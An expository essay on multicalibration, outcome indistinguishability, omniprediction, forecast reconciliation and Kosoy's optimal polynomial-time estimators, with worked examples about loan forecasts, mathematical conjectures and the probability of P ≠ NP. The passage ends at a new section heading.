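Many hardness results in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis about 3-SAT, but none of the lower bounds above relied on it. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) also refutes it. A research version of Claude found the paper's algorithm, which also counts the solutions, and the result has a proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

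| Lower bound | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues: running time grows at least as a power of the number of groups | Cryptographic assumptions (pseudorandom functions) |
| *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*: about 1/ε³ cases | Nothing about computation |
| Lu and colleagues: about 1/ε^2.5 cases for calibrated multiaccuracy | Nothing about computation |
| Okoroafor: about d/ε³ cases with a search tool | The learner has no other access to the groups |
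| Okoroafor: no efficient estimate of the multicalibration error | NP is not contained in BPP |

The bounds on data hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power, so no new algorithm can get around them. The assumption about NP and BPP is a stronger form of P ≠ NP that also rules out polynomial-time algorithms that use randomness. An algorithm that runs in 2^o(n) time would not refute this assumption, because that running time is faster than exponential but can still be far slower than polynomial.

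The cryptographic bound is the most vulnerable to future algorithms. It requires functions that take exponential time to break, because a power of the number of groups is exponential in the length of the secret key. An attacker can rewrite the search for a key as a 3-SAT problem, but the problem usually has many more variables than the key has bits, so a new 3-SAT algorithm may not be faster than trying every key.

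### An audit by hand

An auditor with a short list of groups doesn't need any of this machinery. Suppose a system gives about 50% to a set of claims in one cell, and the auditor wants to detect a gap of 10 percentage points. The observed share of true claims among n independent claims has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 95% margin of error of 10 points,

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

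Twenty groups and 10 forecast levels make 200 cells. At the 95% level, about 10 of them would look miscalibrated by chance even if the system were perfectly calibrated. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk of a false alarm by 200. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.66, and the requirement to about 335 claims per cell.

If the groups don't overlap and the claims fall evenly across the cells, the audit takes 200 × 335 = 67,000 claims with known answers. If each claim belongs to five groups, 13,400 could be enough. Real claims won't be spread so evenly. The auditor would have to sample about 335,000 claims to find 335 for a cell that holds one claim in a thousand.

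Even these numbers are optimistic, because when the true gap is exactly 10 points, the observed gap falls below 10 about half the time and the auditor misses it. Catching it 80% of the time takes about 196 claims for a single cell, or 507 per cell for all 200 cells. Halving the gap to 5 points quadruples every figure. Increasing the number of groups from 20 to a million raises the basic requirement only from 335 to about 855 claims per cell.

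The correction works only if the auditor chooses the groups before seeing the results. Someone who searches the data for a group that looks miscalibrated needs new claims to confirm it. Patching has the same problem, because each patch determines which cells the algorithm checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues handle this with a method from data privacy. The algorithm submits its current forecast for a cell and learns a noisy estimate of the true rate only if the forecast is far off. This limits how much the predictor can overfit the sample.

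### Quantities that cannot be calibrated

The probability that a claim is true is the mean of an outcome that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. AI systems also estimate other quantities, such as medians and error bars, but not all such quantities can meet this standard. In *The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration*, Noarov and Roth (2023) proved that, under mild conditions, multicalibration is possible for a continuous property of a distribution if and only if the property is elicitable.

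A property of a distribution is elicitable if there is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the property's true value. Squared error is such a penalty for the mean, and similar penalties exist for the median and other quantiles, but none exists for the variance.

Even a perfect forecaster of variance can fail the calibration test. Suppose proofs of one kind of theorem always take 10 pages, and proofs of another kind, equally common, always take 30. The variance is zero for each kind, so a perfect forecaster reports zero for both. But the lengths of all the proofs with a forecast of zero have a variance of 100, so the forecaster fails. Means don't have this problem, because mixing two groups with a mean of 30 gives another group with a mean of 30.

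This problem goes away if the forecaster predicts the mean along with the variance and is tested among cases that share both forecasts. The two kinds of theorem then fall into different groups, and each group has a variance of zero, as predicted. So an AI system has to report its best estimate as well as its variance to be held to this standard. Noarov and Roth prove that the same approach works for the average loss in the worst cases, a common measure of financial risk, if the forecaster also reports the matching quantile. In the 2026 analysis of sample complexity, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε³ for quantiles of reasonably smooth distributions, the same rate as for means.

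### Who chooses the groups?

Whoever trains or audits the system decides which groups count. Defining groups by a type of computation, such as all small decision trees, covers groups nobody thought of, but people must still decide which attributes the rules may use, how complex the rules may be and how small a group may be.

These decisions can let a predictor meet the guarantee while still treating qualified applicants badly. If the only attribute in the data is whether an applicant belongs to the disadvantaged community, no rule can separate the applicants with steady jobs from the rest. If few people in the community ever received loans, there may be too few repayment records to test any smaller group within it.

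Groups outside the collection sometimes get partial protection. If a group and the whole population both have a total error below α, the rest of the population has a total error below 2α. If an unlisted group differs from a listed one by a share δ of the population, its total error is at most α + δ. But this second bound is almost useless for a small group inside a large one.

Patching can even make forecasts worse for such a group. The lender's model gave 30% to all 250 applicants with steady jobs, and a patch raises the forecast to 80%. Suppose 50 of the 250 are seasonal workers, of whom 15 would repay. The original forecast was right for them, and the new one is 50 points too high. The Brier score still improves, because the forecasts for the other 200 applicants improve more in total than those for the seasonal workers worsen. The error will remain until someone adds seasonal workers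 to the collection or chooses a class of rules that can pick them out.

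## What does a pass tell you about a group, a decision or a single claim?

A predictor that passes every test in a collection has no large average error that those tests can find. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes this guarantee by comparing real outcomes with simulated ones. Each simulated outcome is the result of tossing a coin weighted by the predictor's forecast for that case. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if no allowed test can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

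The lender's original model, which gave all 1,000 applicants a 30% chance of repaying, fails. Of the 250 with steady jobs, 200 would repay, but only about 75 do in the simulated records. A test that flags every applicant who has a steady job and repays would flag 20% of the real records and about 7.5% of the simulated ones. The difference is 0.125, the same as the weighted error found earlier for this group.

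The two numbers match because every test of this kind is a weighted test in disguise. Let A(x, y) be 1 if the test flags case x with outcome y, and 0 otherwise. Since y is either 0 or 1,

A(x, y) = A(x, 0) + y · [A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)]

Write w(x) for the part in square brackets and ỹ for a simulated outcome, which has an average of f. Subtracting the simulated version from the real one gives

E[A(x, y)] − E[A(x, ỹ)] = E[w(x) · (y − f)]

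A predictor can pass and still be wrong about every case. Suppose half the claims in a set are true, and no efficient test can tell which ones better than chance. A forecaster who gives every claim a 50% probability then passes every efficient test, although the right answer for each claim is 0% or 100%. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can produce an incorrect model that no efficient inspection would expose.

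### How much may the tester see?

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The board could have any of four levels of access to it. In the table, s is the size of the tests, q is the number of queries a test may make to the program, d is the length of a patient's record in bits, and ε is the tolerance.

| Access | What the board can use | Size of a predictor that can pass |
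|---|---|---|
| None | A patient's record and outcome | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample | Also the forecast for that patient | O(s/ε²) |
| Query ("oracle") | Also the forecasts for any other patients it asks about | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | Also the program's code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)), for tests of polynomial size |

Tests with no access to the forecasts correspond to multiaccuracy, because their weights can depend only on the case. Tests with sample access correspond to multicalibration, because they can single out the patients who received a particular forecast. At both levels, a predictor can pass while being only slightly more complex than the tests.

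Tests with query access to the predictor are much more demanding. Suppose the cases include computational problems of increasing difficulty, and the answer to a harder problem can be worked out from the answers to a few easier ones. A tester can query the predictor for the easier answers and use them to check its forecast on the harder problem. Passing simple tests can therefore require the predictor to solve problems that the tester could not have solved alone.

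Dwork and colleagues prove that a predictor may have to be far more complex than such tests to pass them. One version of the proof assumes that counting k-cliques, sets of k points all connected to each other, takes n^Ω(k) time in a network of n points. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied this assumption. OpenAI's refutation of the hypothesis in October 2026, which The New York Times reported, removed an important reason to believe the assumption, although a fast algorithm for 3-SAT does not directly give one for cliques. Another version assumes only that BPP ≠ PSPACE, meaning that some problems solvable with modest memory have no fast randomised algorithm.

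The result supports giving auditors at least query access to any program whose forecasts they check. It also limits what a multicalibration audit can establish about an AI system, because the audit uses only the system's forecasts on a sample of claims. A tester who could also ask about each claim's negation or special cases might find errors that the audit missed.

### One set of forecasts for many decisions

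People with different stakes can use the same forecast. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a heart disease model that a doctor might use to decide whether to recommend daily aspirin or cardiac catheterisation, a far riskier procedure. In machine learning, people usually train a separate model for each loss function, which sets how bad each kind of mistake is. An omnipredictor is a single model that serves a family of loss functions. For any loss in the family, a user can choose actions as if the forecasts were true probabilities and do almost as well as the best rule in some comparison class.

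Suppose, for example, that a mathematician is deciding which of the 100 algebra and combinatorics claims to rely on. She loses 4 points for each false claim she relies on and 1 point for each true claim she ignores, so relying on a claim is worthwhile only if its probability is above 80%. With forecasts of 90% for algebra and 50% for combinatorics, she relies only on the algebra claims. Five of those are false and 25 of the combinatorics claims are true, for a total loss of 5 × 4 + 25 × 1 = 45 points. A second mathematician loses 1 point for each false claim he relies on and 4 for each true claim he ignores, so he relies on any claim with a probability above 20%. He therefore uses all 100 claims and loses 30 points, one for each false claim.

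The forecaster who says 70% to everything serves the second mathematician equally well. But the first mathematician would rely on nothing and lose 70 points, whereas following the simple rule "rely on algebra" would lose only 45. That forecaster is calibrated but isn't an omnipredictor for rules based on the subject.

In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022) found a short proof that uses simulated outcomes. Let ℓ(y, t) be the loss from action t when the outcome is y, let k(f) be the best action if f is the true probability, and let c be any rule in the comparison class.

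1. In the simulated world, f is the true probability, so E[ℓ(ỹ, k(f))] ≤ E[ℓ(ỹ, c(x))].
2. Replacing ỹ with the real outcome y on the left changes little if f is calibrated, because k(f) depends only on the forecast.
3. Replacing ỹ with y on the right changes the cost by E[(ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x))) · (y − f)]. This is a multiaccuracy test, with a weight that depends on the rule and the loss.

If f passes both kinds of test, the inequality still holds approximately for real outcomes. So the proof needs multiaccuracy, but it needs calibration only over the whole population. If c is a yes-or-no rule, the weight in step 3 takes one value when c outputs yes and another when it outputs no. Multiaccuracy on the groups defined by the rules is then enough for any bounded loss.

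For rules with many possible outputs, the weight in step 3 can be much more complicated than the rule itself. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues show that the weight stays simple for the losses behind linear and logistic regression, so calibrated multiaccuracy works for those too. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues proved that full multicalibration works for all convex losses that don't change too abruptly, including squared and absolute error, and showed that it can fail for non-convex ones.

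Neither half of calibrated multiaccuracy is very powerful alone. *On Learning, Fairness, and Complexity* (Casacuberta Puig, 2025) shows that there is no general way to turn a multiaccurate predictor into even a weak learner, but that adding overall calibration gives a strong learner, one that nearly matches the best rule in the class. The combination also takes little computation. In the 2022 analysis, with a tolerance of 0.1 and a weak learner that returns rules with a correlation of at least 0.1, it takes on the order of 100 searches, about as many as multiaccuracy alone, while the multicalibration algorithm used for comparison takes about a million.

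But under calibrated multiaccuracy, acting on the forecasts can still be worse than ignoring them within a single group. The forecaster in the earlier example gives 80% to half of the claims in each subject and 20% to the other half. In algebra, 70% of the first half and 30% of the second are true. In combinatorics, the shares are 90% and 10%. Suppose there are 100 claims in each subject, and a user loses 3 points by relying on a false claim and 1 by ignoring a true one, so that relying on a claim makes sense above 75%. A user who acts on the forecasts loses 80 points in total. This beats every rule based on the subject alone, the best of which is to rely on nothing and lose 100. Yet 60 of the 80 points are lost in algebra, where relying on nothing would lose only 50. A multicalibrated predictor would give the correct 70% and 30% in algebra, both below 75%, so the user would rely on none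 of those claims.

*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) reports that one earlier omniprediction method needed about 1/ε¹⁰ cases, compared with 1/ε² for minimising a single known loss. Later multicalibration methods need about 1/ε³.

### When the population changes

All of these guarantees hold on average over a particular population. Suppose the forecaster who says 70% to everything faces a set of claims that is 20% algebra and 80% combinatorics. Of these claims, 58% are true (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%), so the forecasts are 12 points too high. The forecaster who says 90% for algebra and 50% for combinatorics remains calibrated on this and any other mix of the two.

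Reweighting explains the difference. Let w(x) be how many times as common a case like x is in the new population as in the old one. In the example, w is 0.4 for algebra and 1.6 for combinatorics. If the share of true claims among cases of each kind stays the same, then

E_new[y − f] = E_old[w(x) · (y − f)]

The average error in the new population is therefore a weighted error in the old one. A predictor that passed the test with that weight has a small average error after the change. If it also passed with that weight applied separately at each forecast level, it stays calibrated. No one has to know in advance which change will happen, as long as the tests include the right weights.

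The guarantee weakens as the new population differs more from the old one. If no case is more than W times as common in the new population as in the old, an error of α in the original tests can become an error of up to Wα. For example, if a group that made up 1% of the old population makes up all of the new one, W is 100, and a tolerance of 0.005 allows an error of up to 50 percentage points. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of case that never appeared in the old population.

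The assumption about stable shares can also fail. In a recession, applicants with steady jobs may repay less often than before, and reweighting old records won't show it. The share of true claims among mathematical claims with a given description can change too, even though the truth of each claim doesn't. If AI systems settle the easier claims in a subject first, the share of true claims may differ between the settled claims and those still open, even if the tests can't distinguish the two sets.

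### Two predictors that pass and disagree

Even with a fixed population, passing does not determine the forecast for any one case. Suppose a predictor comfortably passes on 10,000 claims, with at least 100 claims in every cell. Changing its forecast for a single claim from 90% to 10% moves that claim to another cell and changes the share of true claims in each cell by about one percentage point at most. The altered predictor also passes, so the tests cannot show which forecast for that claim is better, even though the two differ by 80 percentage points.

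Passing predictors can also disagree about many claims at once. Suppose one predictor looks only at whether a computer search has checked a conjecture in many cases, and another looks only at whether most specialists believe it. There are 100 conjectures of each kind:

| Conjectures | Share true | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked and believed | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Checked but doubted | 60% | 80% | 40% |
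| Unchecked but believed | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Unchecked and doubted | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The first predictor gives 80% to the 200 checked conjectures, of which 160 are true, and 40% to the other 200. Both figures are right on average. The second predictor is calibrated for the same reason, and both predictors have a Brier score of 0.20. If the table has the same proportions within algebra and within combinatorics, both are also multicalibrated for the two subjects, yet their predictions differ by 40 percentage points on half of the conjectures. The first predictor would no longer be multicalibrated if the believed conjectures were added to the collection of groups, and neither would the second if the checked ones were added.

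### The reference class problem

Someone estimating the probability that a checked but doubted conjecture is true could use the success rate of checked conjectures or that of doubted ones. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A case belongs to many groups with different rates, and the data don't determine which group's rate to use. The most specific group would be ideal, but it may contain only the case itself.

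*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with an old puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. How likely is it that Alfred, the only Canadian Scout, paid? The estimate is 1% based on all attendees, 90% based on the Scouts and 67% based on the Canadians.

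Taken literally, these numbers imply that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make 11, so if only 10 people paid, one of them must have been both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. But if 12 people had paid in total, any probability for Alfred from 0 to 1 would be consistent with the averages of all three groups, because the forecasts for the other people could be adjusted to keep those averages the same.

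The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem arises under every major interpretation of probability. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) relies on this argument in a debate about medicine and concludes that treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't solve it. A doctor still has to decide which facts about a patient should shape the belief.

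Dawid's *On Individual Risk* compares two ways of giving meaning to a probability for one person. The first goes from group to individual, by finding a suitable group and using its rate, and it faces the reference class problem. The second goes from individual to group, by starting with a forecast for each person and checking those forecasts against the rates in many groups. Multicalibration takes the second approach. This avoids having to pick one group, but it leaves more than one acceptable answer, as the examples above show. After surveying both approaches and many interpretations of probability, Dawid still found individual risk "subtle and elusive".

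### Turning a disagreement into a test

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives a partial answer. It proves that if two predictors disagree substantially on many cases, their disagreement reveals a group on which at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose the forecasts differ by more than ε on a share α of the population. Split those cases into the ones where the first forecast is higher and the ones where the second is. One of these two groups holds at least α/2 of the population. Within it, the two average forecasts differ by more than ε, so whatever the true rate is, at least one of them must be off by ε/2 or more. Shifting that predictor's forecasts by its average error lowers its Brier score by at least

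(α/2) · (ε/2)² = αε²/8

The procedure then repeats with the improved predictor. Like patching, it must end, and it ends only when the predictors differ by more than ε on less than a share α of cases.

In the example of the 400 conjectures, the first predictor gives 80% to those that are checked but doubted, and the second gives them 40%. In fact 60% of these are true, so both predictors are off by 20 points. Both are also off by 20 points on the conjectures that are unchecked but believed. Correcting the predictions for both groups makes the predictors agree completely and lowers each Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18.

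The procedure stops here because the two predictors now agree, but they still share errors. Both give 80% to the checked and believed conjectures, all of which are true, and 40% to the unchecked and doubted ones, 20% of which are true. In this case an ordinary calibration check would find the errors, since everything given 80% is now true, and correcting them would lower the score to 0.16. Other shared errors might not show up in any test that anyone thought to run.

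The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the predictors are or how much they know about each case. Roth and Tolbert consider two predictors with Brier scores of at most 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, it takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 labelled cases to make them agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. With the constants in the original theorem, the worst-case limit is 25,600 rounds. The labelled cases must be ones neither predictor has trained on.

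Roth and colleagues also extend the method to challenges from many people. A "contestable" model comes with a fixed set of labelled cases. Anyone may propose a group on which they think the model is wrong, and the model changes if the group is large enough and the error is real. The number of challenges it can handle grows exponentially with the number of labelled cases.

This does little for a person in the small remainder. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. Roth and colleagues can't say which forecast for Kasey is right. They suggest that because there are few such people, an institution could send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast favours them. Their limit on the remaining disagreement is also weaker for smaller groups. If the share of cases on which the models differ by more than ε is below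 α, then the models' average forecasts for a group with share μ of the population can differ by at most α/μ + ε. With α and ε both at 0.01, that limit is 3 percentage points for half the population. For a group of 1% it is 101 points, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100 points.

### What probability should P ≠ NP have?

Suppose an AI system has passed a large multicalibration audit on mathematical claims, and it gives P ≠ NP a 90% probability. The conjecture belongs to many sets: claims that some problem is hard to compute, conjectures that most specialists believe, problems that have stayed open for decades, and claims that the system gives a 90% probability. The share of claims that are true may well differ between these sets, and P ≠ NP is a very unusual member of each.

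Ryan Williams's probabilities, 80% for P ≠ NP and 70% for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, show how much a forecast can depend on what the forecaster takes into account. The hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, so these numbers leave a 30% chance that the hypothesis is false, including a 10% chance that it is false and P ≠ NP is true. Someone who held these numbers and learned only that the hypothesis had been refuted should therefore lower P ≠ NP from 80% to 10/30, or about 33%. They could also decide that the original numbers were poor and start again, perhaps using the record of other hardness conjectures. Multicalibration doesn't determine which of these they should do.

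The audit does give some reason to trust the system's 90% over the same number from a system that failed, because it shows that the method behind the forecast has no large errors on the groups tested. That is what matters to someone who uses the system on hundreds of similar claims, since about 90% of the claims given 90% should turn out true. But lowering the forecast for P ≠ NP alone to 60% would barely change the audit's results, so they can't justify 90% over 60% for this one claim.

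The audit may also have covered the wrong population, because it can use only claims with known answers. Open problems such as P versus NP, which mathematicians have failed to settle for over fifty years, may differ from settled ones in ways the tests don't capture. If they do, the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Reconciliation can help if two systems disagree about more than one conjecture. Suppose a second system gives P ≠ NP only 60%. If the two systems agree on everything else, there is no group to test. But if the second system is also 30 points lower on hundreds of other hardness conjectures, the ones with known answers can show that at least one system is wrong about them on average. Correcting that system also moves its forecast for P ≠ NP. This makes the forecast more defensible, but not necessarily more accurate. The patch for applicants with steady jobs improved the lender's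 forecasts overall but made those for seasonal workers much worse, and P ≠ NP could be a similar exception.

The guarantee for decisions has the same limit, since it applies to the average loss over many claims. A mathematician who relies on 100 claims at 90% can plan for about 10 failures. Someone whose work depends entirely on P ≠ NP can't offset a failure there with successes elsewhere, and they can't tell from the system's record on other claims whether 90% was the right number to act on.

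## Can mathematical questions have probabilities that no efficient test can fault?

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked what probability a reasoner with limited computing time should assign to a mathematical question. She started from the reasoner, whereas a multicalibration auditor starts with a collection of tests and checks whether a predictor passes them. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced her answer as a framework for reasoning under logical uncertainty.

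Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, begins with a bet. Two friends see a car with the licence plate 7614829, and one of them, who is only guessing, offers 10-to-1 odds that the number is composite. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, and here 1/ln n is about 0.063. The number is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. It isn't divisible by 3 or 5 either, which raises the chance by factors of 3/2 and 5/4:

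0.063 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.24

Kosoy rounds 1/ln n to 0.06 and gets about 22%. Either figure justifies taking the bet, which pays off on average if the chance of a prime is above 1/11, or about 9%. The bet loses, however, because the number is 271 × 28,099.

More work would at first have made the estimate worse. Ruling out every prime below 100 in the same way would have raised it to about 52%, and ruling out every prime below 271 to about 63%. Dividing by 271 would then have lowered it to zero. Each estimate is reasonable for someone who has done only that much computing.

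### Two conditions

Kosoy defines probabilities relative to a distributional decision problem, not for a single question in isolation. Such a problem is a set of yes-or-no questions together with a rule for drawing them at random. The rule has a size setting k. For example, each question might be whether a random k-digit number is prime. Here x is the question drawn, y is its answer, and f(x) is the estimate, which the estimator must compute in time polynomial in k.

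Her first condition is that no efficient rival has a noticeably better Brier score. For every polynomial-time rival g,

E[(f − y)²] ≤ E[(g − y)²] + ε(k)

The allowance ε(k) shrinks towards zero as k grows. In the strictest version, it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k² and every higher power of 1/k. Some allowance is necessary because a rival can have any finite list of correct answers built in. The condition therefore guarantees only what happens as k grows, not what happens at any particular value of k.

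The other condition is that no efficient function predicts the estimator's errors. For every polynomial-time test w with bounded values, which may use both the question and the estimate,

|E[w · (y − f)]| ≤ ε(k)

An estimator that passes every such test also has a nearly optimal score. For any rival g,

E[(f − y)²] = E[(g − y)²] − E[(g − f)²] + 2E[(g − f) · (y − f)]

The middle term can only improve f's score relative to g's. The last term is twice the result of a test with w = g − f, which is efficient because both algorithms are. So f's score is at most 2ε worse than g's.

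The reverse argument gives a weaker bound. Suppose no efficient rival can improve on f's score by more than ε, but a test w with values between −1 and 1 finds an error of δ. Then f + δw is an efficient rival and, as in patching, its score is better by at least δ², so δ is at most √ε. For example, if ε is 0.0001, a test might still find an error of 0.01. The weaker bound makes no difference in the strictest version, where the allowance shrinks faster than every power of 1/k, because the allowance's square root does too.

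### Calibration comes free

The condition on tests is multiaccuracy with every efficient function as a test. Multiaccuracy on a short list of groups does not imply calibration, but this condition does, because the estimator is efficient enough for a test to run it. A test can compute f(x) and give a weight of 1 to questions with estimates between 70% and 80%, and 0 to the rest. It can also give weight only to those in a particular group, provided a polynomial-time algorithm can recognise the group. The estimator is therefore multicalibrated for all such groups, up to the allowance.

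The guarantee is weaker for small cells. Patching a cell improves the score by α, its share of the questions, times the squared gap, so the gap can be at most √(ε/α). With ε = 0.0001, the limit is 1 percentage point for the whole population but 10 points for a cell with 1% of the questions.

Using every efficient test also limits how far two successful estimators can disagree. The two predictors of 400 conjectures described earlier passed the same tests but differed by 40 points on half the conjectures. If f and g both pass every efficient test, their difference f − g is one of those tests. Applying it to both estimators and subtracting the results gives

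E[(f − g)²] ≤ 2ε

With ε = 0.001, the two estimates can differ by 20 points or more on at most 5% of questions. This resembles Dawid's result that two computably calibrated forecasters must come to agree, except that here the agreement is an average over questions of the same size. Average agreement does not determine the estimate for any one question.

### An earlier theorem about fixed budgets

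Seven years before Kosoy's paper, complexity theorists had proved something similar. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009), considered an arbitrary function g with values between 0 and 1 and an arbitrary collection of tests. They proved that there is always a simulator h, built from a limited number of the tests, such that

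|E[w · (g − h)]| ≤ ε for every test w in the collection

This is the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. Its name comes from graph theory, where it implies that any large network can be approximated by a simple one whose complexity depends on the required accuracy and not on the size of the original. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) points out that the lemma's condition is exactly multiaccuracy. One proof of the lemma is essentially the patching argument, with the same limit of 1/ε² corrections.

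Like any multiaccurate predictor, the simulator may be wrong about most inputs. But Trevisan and colleagues show that when g is always 0 or 1, the average absolute error of h is at most about twice that of any function in the collection. The factor of two arises because absolute error penalises honest uncertainty. Suppose 90% of a set of claims are true and nobody can tell which. Forecasting 90% for each claim gives an average absolute error of 0.18, while forecasting 100% gives 0.10. With squared error, the 90% forecast does better, scoring 0.09 against 0.10, so the Brier score, which Kosoy uses, favours the honest forecast.

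The simulator also has to be larger than the tests it fools. If the tests are circuits of size s, then h has size s times a power of 1/ε. Trevisan and colleagues show that something like this is unavoidable, because for every s there is a function that no simulator of size s can imitate well enough to fool tests that are only polynomially larger. Kosoy's tests can run for any polynomial amount of time, including much longer than the estimator does, so the regularity lemma can't supply the estimator she requires.

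### Rules of probability for bounded reasoners

Kosoy proves that estimators that pass every efficient test obey approximate versions of several familiar rules.

| Rule | Version for estimators | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) | The sum of the two estimates is optimal for "A or B" | A and B can't both be true |
| P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B) | The ratio of the two estimates is optimal for A among questions where B is true | B is not too rare |
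| P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B) | The product of the two estimates is optimal for "A and B" | An efficient algorithm can simulate B without learning anything about A |

The sum rule holds because errors add when terms are summed. If a test finds an error of at most ε in each of two terms, it finds an error of at most 2ε in their sum.

One way to estimate the probability of A given B is to divide the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B. Another is to build a new estimator just for the questions where B is true. By the ratio rule, the two methods give nearly the same answers on those questions. If B is hard enough to predict, they nearly agree even where B is false. This gives a definite answer to some "what if" questions about mathematics, whereas in ordinary logic anything follows from a false assumption.

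The product rule needs a notion of independence for answers that are already fixed. Suppose each question contains two problems drawn separately, one that determines A and one that determines B. Given the first problem, an efficient algorithm can generate new second problems together with their answers. Learning the real answer to B then helps with A no more than what the algorithm could generate itself. If the estimates for A and B are 60% and 50%, the estimate for both together is 30%. Kosoy proves the rule for such cases but does not define independence in general.

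All these rules hold only approximately, on average over the questions, and as k grows. Even an estimate of 100% doesn't guarantee a yes, since the Brier score allows confident mistakes if they are rare enough.

### A question whose best answer is 50%

Fast algorithms can tell exactly whether a number is prime, so no intermediate probability for primality can pass every efficient test. Kosoy acknowledges that her licence-plate example strictly falls outside her framework. She suggests that a tighter limit on computing could bring it back in, such as allowing only problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel.

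Her formal example comes from cryptography and uses a one-way function H, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone chooses two random strings of k binary digits, x and r, and publishes H(x) and r. The question is whether the digits of x at the positions where r has a 1 add up to an odd number. For example, if x is 1011 and r is 0110, the relevant digits are the second and third digits of x, 0 and 1, so the answer is yes.

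If no two inputs to H give the same output, the published information determines the answer. Anyone who knows x can work it out at once. But by a theorem of Goldreich and Levin, no efficient algorithm without x can guess the answer noticeably better than chance. Cryptographers call such an answer a hard-core predicate.

Kosoy proves that an estimate of 50% for every question is optimal here. Its Brier score is 0.25. Suppose another efficient estimator scored 0.24. Its average absolute error would be at most √0.24, or about 0.49. An algorithm that answered yes with the estimated probability would then be right at least 51% of the time, which contradicts the theorem if the advantage persists as k grows. So if suitable one-way functions exist, there are mathematical questions for which 50% is the right probability for any efficient reasoner, even though every answer follows from the published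 information.

### When such an estimator exists

For most problems, nobody can prove which efficient estimate is best. Kosoy avoids this difficulty in two existence theorems by making the computing budget a separate setting, so an estimator can improve on the same questions as it gets more time.

This helps because the best Brier score achievable within a budget can't rise as the budget grows, and it can't go below zero. Suppose it is 0.25 with a budget of 100 steps. If each squaring of the budget lowered the score by at least 0.01, it would reach zero within 25 squarings, so at least one of the first 26 squarings must lower it by less than 0.01. At the budget just before that squaring, even rivals with the square of the estimator's time do hardly any better. Kosoy's allowance in these theorems averages the shortfall over budgets on a scale of this kind, so extra time can still help a lot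 at some budgets.

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, similarly avoid the limit found by Trevisan and colleagues. They prove that any yes-or-no function, even a partly random one, has a polynomial-size simulator that fools polynomially larger tests, up to a constant tolerance. The size of the tests depends on the function instead of being fixed in advance.

However, the right budget may be far too large to reach in practice. Starting from 100 steps, 25 squarings give a number with 67 million digits. Under Kosoy's allowance, a question also counts as fully settled even if answering it takes somewhat more than polynomial time, such as k^(log k) steps.

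Kosoy's first existence theorem covers every distributional decision problem, including ones that no algorithm can solve. It gives the estimator an advice string, a short text that may depend on the size of the questions and the budget but not on the particular question. The advice is the best program of the permitted length, and the estimator runs it. Kosoy calls this "rather trivial". All the difficulty is in writing the advice, which may take an enormous computation or be impossible for any algorithm.

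The other theorem needs no advice if an efficient algorithm can generate random questions along with their answers. The person who sets the one-way function puzzle can do this by choosing x first, much as an examiner can set a question that they couldn't have solved themselves. The answers may be noisy as long as they are right on average. The estimator then works as follows:

1. Generate a sample of questions with answers.
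2. Run every program up to a certain length on the whole sample, stopping each run when the budget is spent.
3. Pick the program with the lowest average squared error.
4. Run that program on the real question.

With a limit of a million steps per run, Kosoy's construction tries every program of up to 19 bits on 130,321 sample questions. This takes up to 10¹⁷ steps in total for about a million programs, each shorter than three characters of text. Including programs of 1,000 bits would require a limit of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps per run. If some faster method found an estimator, it would be hard to prove that estimator optimal, because the proof would have to show that no efficient estimator does better.

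Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose all questions of the same size have the same answer. "Always yes" and "always no" are both efficient estimators, and at each size one of them is always right. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as both, so it must be nearly perfect. If no efficient algorithm can work out the answer from the size, no such estimator exists. Kosoy uses this argument to show that an optimal estimator without advice is also unlikely to exist for a problem general enough to represent all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

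### "There are no odd perfect numbers"

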